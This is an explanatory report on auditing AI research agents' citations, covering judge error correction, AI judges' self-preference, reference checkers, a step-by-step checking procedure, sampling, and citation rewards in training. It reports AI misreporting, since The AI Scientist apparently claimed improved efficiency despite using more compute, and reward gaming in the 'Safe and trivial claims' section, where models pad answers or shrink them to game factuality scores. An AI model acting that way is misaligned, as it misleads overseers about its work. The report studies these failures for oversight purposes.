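Researchers who know how often a judge errs in each direction can correct its overall result. They need two rates from the validation sample: sensitivity, the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The claims a judge accepts are a mixture of correct and mistaken acceptances:

Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

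Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 45% of claims, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 93%. The true share of supported claims is (0.45 + 0.93 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.93 − 1), or about 56%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 559 would be supported, and the judge would accept 419 of them. It would also accept 31 of the 441 unsupported claims, for a total of 450, or 45%.

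Agnoli and colleagues used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. HallOumi's sensitivity was 76.1% (51 of 67) and its specificity 90.9% (30 of 33), so the correction raised the estimated support rate from 47.1% to 56.7%.

The correction also widened the 95% confidence interval from 46.1–48.2% to 45.3–68.6%. The first interval was narrow because HallOumi had judged more than 12,000 statements, but the error rates used in the correction came from only 100. If HallOumi had accepted six of the 33 unsupported statements instead of three, the corrected rate would have been about 50%. Having people check a few hundred more statements would narrow the interval far more than having HallOumi judge thousands more.

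The formula assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge errs as often on the full set as on the sample. It corrects only the total and cannot identify which verdicts are wrong. A correction for one agent may also be wrong for another whose reports have longer sentences or more numbers, because the judge could make more mistakes on those reports.

Some audits instead report how often people confirm each verdict. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators reviewed labels from VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking tool. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If a tool with those rates marked 20% of a report's claims as unsupported, about 15% of the claims would actually be unsupported (0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.03). About a third of the "unsupported" labels would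 be wrong, so a person should review them before anyone deletes a claim.

### Judges that favor their own models

A judge may also be lenient toward text written by the same model or by another model from the same developer. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at checking answers from Microsoft's New Bing, but cautioned against too much optimism because GPT-4 had also written those answers. In Hirsch's newer study, the judge, GPT-5 mini, also wrote the notes and chapters in one of the agents it assessed.

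A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates the two by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the preference seems to come mostly from the text.

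The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favor models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found such a preference, including one that adjusted for answer quality. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this kind.

These studies mostly concern the quality or safety of answers, which depends more on a judge's taste than whether a page supports a claim. The video study is closer to that second task, and one of its judges, Gemini 3 Flash, checked claims by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini flagged far fewer claims than GPT-5.2 did, but a difference in strictness explains this better than favoritism toward a model from the same family. Grok, which comes from a different company, gave the same verdict as Gemini on more than 96% of claims, and Gemini agreed with the human annotators more often than either of the other judges. However,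 the comparison with the annotators may make Gemini look more reliable than it is, because the researchers used its verdicts to choose which claims the annotators would see.

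## How to check that a report is faithful to its sources

To check whether a report is faithful to its sources, an overseer needs the text of those sources and, for some errors, a record of what the agent read but did not cite. Opening every link and finding a relevant page doesn't show that the report is faithful.

### What existence checkers catch

Existence checkers look up each reference in search engines and scholarly databases. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares a reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifier with public records. It labels the reference fake if no such publication exists or if any field does not match, so it also labels as fake a reference that names the wrong author for a real paper.

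They tested it and several other tools on 467 faulty and 2,889 genuine references, most of them from academic manuscripts.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% |

Shi and colleagues built both the winning checker and the test, which may have given the checker an advantage. False alarms also depend on how tidy the references are. In a second test, which used official bibliography entries, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references. Someone therefore has to confirm each flag before acting on it. The machine learning conference ICLR automatically screened its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fake references, but reported a significant false-positive rate, according to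 *HALLMARK* (2026).

CiteAudit's checker never compares a citing sentence with the paper it cites. If the asthma page were a journal article, all four sentences that misreport it would pass.

### A checking procedure

The steps below run roughly from least to most effort, so a claim that fails an early step needs no further checking until someone corrects it. The effort given for each step is a rough estimate for one claim and rises with the length of the source.

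| Step | What it can catch | Can software do it? | Record needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the source | Invented references, wrong authors | Mostly | Full reference, link and date of access | Seconds |
| 2. Locate the exact passage | Claims that appear nowhere on the page | Often | Text of the page as the agent saw it | Seconds, or a minute by hand |
| 3. Match quotations word for word | Altered and invented quotations | Yes | The same text | Almost nothing |
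| 4. Test support | Misattribution, overstatement | Partly | The claim and the passage | One model call, or a minute or two by hand |
| 5. Read the surrounding text | Lost qualifications | Partly | The whole document and the user's question | Minutes, or longer for a scientific paper |
| 6. Look for merged sources | Conflation | Partly | All the cited pages, and the agent's notes | Minutes |
| 7. Look for contrary sources left out | One-sided reporting | It can make a shortlist | A log of every page the agent retrieved | Up to hours for a whole report |

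The checker confirms that the link leads to the publication, study or speaker the sentence names. If it doesn't, a dated copy of the page from when the agent read it shows whether the agent made an error or the page was edited later.

**Locating the exact passage.** Search software can find candidate passages. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool for building scientific datasets. It retrieves the three paragraphs that best match an extracted answer and highlights the words they share with it. Asking a language model to name the passage is less reliable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that roughly half of the passages that models named were not enough to reproduce the answer. A checker can test a passage by giving a model only that passage, asking the question again and seeing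 whether the answer changes.

The same paper looks for the smallest passage that passes this test. Short passages are quicker to read, but they can leave out context a checker needs, such as the asthma drug's six-month limit.

A text search that ignores line breaks and punctuation can compare every quotation in a report against its source within seconds. A person then needs to read the mismatches, check what any ellipsis has removed and confirm who was speaking.

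To test whether a passage supports a sentence, the checker splits the sentence into single claims and asks whether the passage states or implies each one. An AI judge can do a first pass, though AI judges sometimes accept unsupported claims and reject supported ones. Checking is easier if the agent has marked how it used each passage. The training data in *GenProve* (2026) label every link to a source as quotation, compression or inference. Software can check the quotations, which leaves people more time for the inferences.

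A checker should read at least the sentences on either side of the cited passage, then apply the four-step test for misleading omissions. A model can help if the checker gives it the user's question and tells it to look for limits on the claim instead of confirmation.

To find **merged sources**, the checker writes down the study, group, date and measure that each number belongs to. In "a trial of 900 children, the drug cut attacks by 12%", for example, the 900 may come from one trial and the 12% from another. This check matters most for sentences that draw on several documents. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) includes a summary sentence about Hurricane Harvey. One document supported its claim about unusually warm water, but another contradicted its claim that the storm made landfall as a Category 5 hurricane, when it was a Category 4.

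Checking whether a report left out contrary sources requires the agent's log, because published citations do not show everything the agent visited (*From Prompt to Recommendation*, 2026). Software can group the retrieved pages by topic and show which groups the report ignores. In the hurricane paper's other example, a summary of 60 articles concentrated on business and largely omitted a group of 26 about science. Grouping by topic will not separate two trials of the same drug with opposite results, so someone still has to compare their findings. Without a log, the best substitute is a fresh search for the opposite conclusion, such as "asthma drug no effect". This can reveal contrary evidence but not whether the agent saw it.

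### Citations that point to a passage

Some products locate the passage in advance. Anthropic's Citations feature splits the documents a developer supplies into sentences and passes them to the model, which cites the ones it relied on, according to Anthropic's announcement of the feature. Its citations never point to a document or location outside the supplied material, according to Anthropic's developer guide. This design prevents invented page numbers and misquoted sentences in the citation itself, which can occur when a model writes its own references.

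It cannot ensure that the model has read the sentence fairly. The claim "The drug prevents asthma attacks" could come with a valid pointer to the sentence about 200 adults and 12%. Some claims may also have no citation. In an example that extracts values into named fields, Anthropic tells developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the feature guarantees neither.

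The size of the cited passage also matters. If the source is split into sentences, the citation for the 12% figure stops just before "The effect was gone at six months." Developers can instead divide the source themselves, and a passage of a whole paragraph would include both sentences. Anthropic found in its own tests that the feature had better citation recall and precision than prompting alone, but neither measure penalizes a report for leaving out a qualification.

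### Claim-level auditability

A pointer from a claim to a passage does not record how the agent got from the passage to the claim. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents keep a graph of their evidence as they work. Its nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link records whether one node supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another, and each supporting link has a strength between 0 and 1.

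They define four measures on this graph. The last column applies them to an imaginary report that contains four claims about the asthma drug and five citations.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims | 3 of 4 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source entails the claim ÷ all citations | 3 of 5 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses ÷ all such conflicts | 1 of 2 |
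| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | (2 + 3 + 4 + 7) ÷ 4 = 4 |

Coverage and soundness are similar to the older citation scores, but those scores don't measure contradiction transparency, which is whether a report discloses conflicts between its sources. If two trials disagree and the report cites only one, every citation may be sound even though the report leaves out the conflict.

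Rasheed and colleagues argue that ordinary logs are not enough, citing The AI Scientist, an agent that runs machine learning experiments. It reported "improved training efficiency" although training had used 23% more computation. The logs showed what had run but not why the agent called the result efficient, and evaluators spent hours reconstructing its reasoning. Rasheed and colleagues also argue that graphs do not cost too much, because automated checks of a graph take milliseconds per claim, whereas checking by hand afterwards can cost more than producing the report.

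The paper proposing these measures illustrates them with a constructed example but does not test them on working agents. If the model that wrote the report also builds the graph, it can record support that does not exist. Measuring contradiction transparency requires counting every conflict among the sources, so a person or program must first read them all. Rasheed and colleagues also want software to block unverified claims, but a strict judge would block many true ones.

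Under one definition, a report is auditable if verifying it takes much less effort than generating it. That is a sensible target if verification is compared with a person doing the research. But an agent can write a report in minutes, and hardly any human check will be much faster than that.

### How often people open citations

In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used chatbots, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Only 14 people said they always did.

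In practice, people seem to rarely open the sources that AI summaries cite. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview. The researchers counted only the first three links, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. People who commission a long report may also check more than people making a quick search.

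Even people who are judging accuracy seldom check the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students evaluated answers from nine assistants. They clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over 22%, the highest rates for any assistant, but still gave most assistants satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5. Of 30 academic peer reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 did not check references thoroughly. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) generally presumed that citations were right until something made them suspicious.

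Readers rarely get such a warning when a source is misreported. In an experiment also reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect ones at 3.63. One of the incorrect answers gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Icons showing that an answer had sources made no significant difference, though participants saw only a screenshot, so they could not open the sources. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no evidence that people noticed invalid references, even when they spent longer on an answer because it had references.

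### Whether passage links help

People find more errors when the evidence is next to the claim. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) gave 20 people medical notes with GPT-4 summaries, some of which contained real hallucinations. In half of the tasks, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. On questions about the hallucinated content, this highlighting raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 70% and cut the average time from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. People were about as confident without the highlighting, even though most of their answers were then wrong.

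The links themselves need checking. In one study, medical experts found that 129 of 159 links were completely correct, 18 slightly changed the meaning and 12 were wrong. Each note was only about 300 words long, so the study does not show how well links work in a 30-page paper.

The material an interface shows beside a claim matters as much as how quickly people can reach it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge answers extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another three retrieved paragraphs, and a third an AI-written explanation. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published averages.

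| Help provided | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

People with the AI explanation were the fastest and trusted the answers most, but they missed more than half of the errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so an explanation that argued both sides might do less harm. The paragraphs worked well for simple facts. For answers that summarized several parts of an article, people tended to do better with the full text than with the paragraphs, although the difference was not statistically significant. The wrong answers were outright inventions, such as Alberta instead of Scotland, and an answer that only left out a qualification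 would be harder to spot.

The safest order for an overseer is to read the passage, reach a verdict and then look at an AI judge's verdict. An interface can encourage this by letting readers expand the evidence in stages. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), participants who used such an interface wrote substantially better corrections of AI claims than those who asked a chatbot about the papers, with similar effort.

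### How many claims to check

Suppose an organization has a batch of agent reports with 1,200 claims, and a checker draws 60 at random and finds 6 unsupported. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.10, n is 60, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 4.7% to 20.1%, so the batch could contain between about 56 and 240 unsupported claims. That is enough to show that the reports need work, but not to tell a fairly good agent from a poor one. Checking 240 claims and finding 24 errors would narrow the range to about 7% to 14%. Even if a check of 60 claims found no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%.

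The formula assumes errors are independent. If they cluster in a few bad reports, the real uncertainty is greater, so the 60 claims should come from many reports rather than one or two.

A simple random sample also spends most of its effort on claims that matter little. Suppose 100 of the 1,200 claims drive a decision, such as the main figures and the reasons for a recommendation. A random 60 would include only about five of them. The checker could instead draw 40 from the decisive group and 20 from the rest:

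| Group | Claims | Checked | Unsupported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 100 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Background | 1,100 | 20 | 1 | 5% |

Dividing all 7 errors by all 60 checks would give 11.7%, which is misleading because the sample deliberately contains too many decisive claims. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to its size:

Overall rate = (100 × 15% + 1,100 × 5%) ÷ 1,200 = 5.8%

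The 15% figure is more useful to anyone about to act on the reports. It is also better measured, since one error in 20 is compatible with a background rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The checker should choose the decisive claims before seeing any verdicts, by asking which ones would change the decision if they were wrong. If a report has only a dozen such claims, checking them all is simpler.

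### Training agents to cite better

Developers can reduce the errors that reach a checker. Some fixes need no training, like the two that raised AI-Q's citation recall by about five points. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes one way to score citations. An AI judge gives each claim 1 point if the cited snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not. Separate scores measure whether the snippets are relevant and whether the citations point to snippets that exist. The relevance test can be lenient. In a similar system, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a snippet passes if it supports "some key points" of the statement. A judge given only snippets also cannot penalize an agent for dropping a qualification found elsewhere on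 the page.

DR Tulu was also in the October 2026 study of overstated conclusions, but that study did not include a version of it trained without the citation reward, so it cannot show whether the reward helped.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, combine the two goals of a correct answer and good citations. They break a hard question into single facts and count how many the agent establishes, supports with cited pages and connects to its final answer. The reward is:

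Reward = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × E

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the evidence score relative to that of the best attempt at the same question. A wrong answer scores 0 however well the agent cites it, and a correct answer with no evidence scores 0.7. The judge considers at most 20 links, to stop agents from citing indiscriminately.

This raised average accuracy on four search benchmarks by about 8 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. These figures are for the longer of two input limits. The benchmarks score only the answer, so the gains do not measure how faithfully the agent's sentences reflect their sources.

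### Safe and trivial claims

A model can also learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more useful. The clearest evidence comes from rewards for factual accuracy, which work much like rewards for citation. One such reward is S ÷ (1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that evidence supports. An answer with three supported claims about the asthma drug scores 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Adding six more supported claims, such as "Asthma affects the airways" and "The trial had participants", teaches the reader nothing but raises the score to 9 ÷ 10, or 0.90.

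*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for factual precision alone raised its precision by 24.7 points, but its answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, partly because some facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance kept most of the precision gain (23.1 points) and raised the win rate to 54.4%.

When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated that method with about a tenth of the training, precision rose only slightly, and 36% of the model's biographies contained true claims that did not address the request. Another method in the study shortened answers, some to a single word. It had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%, but averaged 0.4 supported claims per response.

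*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes counting a statement only if it is both correct and necessary, then combining that score with a measure of how much of the required content the answer covers. Padding lowers the first score, and saying too little lowers the second. For citations, the list of required content would also need important qualifications, such as the six months. No study seems to have measured how often citation rewards lead research agents to write safer, emptier reports. Overseers can watch for this by tracking how many decisive claims each report contains and the share with support.

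### The case for and against human checking at scale

The main argument against having people check reports is the cost. The experts who corrected summaries for Kambhamettu and colleagues were paid $60 an hour and took 10 to 25 minutes to compare about 150 words with a 300-word source. At that pace, checking a 5,000-word report would take roughly 6 to 14 hours and cost $330 to $830. It would probably take longer in practice, because the report's sources would probably be much longer than 300 words. Agents can also write reports faster than any organization could hire people to check them.

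People also make mistakes when they check reports. In the wildlife study, people with the full article missed about a quarter of the wrong answers, and even specialists misjudged many planted errors in reports from their own fields. A rushed review can be worse than none if it leads others to assume that someone has read the sources.

The case for human review is partly that software cannot yet reliably judge whether a missing qualification would change a reader's mind, which takes knowledge of the reader and the decision. Human verdicts are also needed to measure how lenient or strict an AI judge is. People also remain responsible for errors, as lawyers have learned from court sanctions.

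There is a good case for checking selectively. Software can identify the sources and match the quotations for every claim, and an AI judge can test whether the sources support each one. People can then fully check every decisive claim, including searching for contrary sources. They can also check a random sample of the other claims, including some the judge accepted, because checking only rejected claims would not reveal errors the judge had missed. Where a wrong claim could injure someone or decide a court case, a person should read the source for every claim that matters. An organization that lacks the resources to do this should ask for a shorter report.
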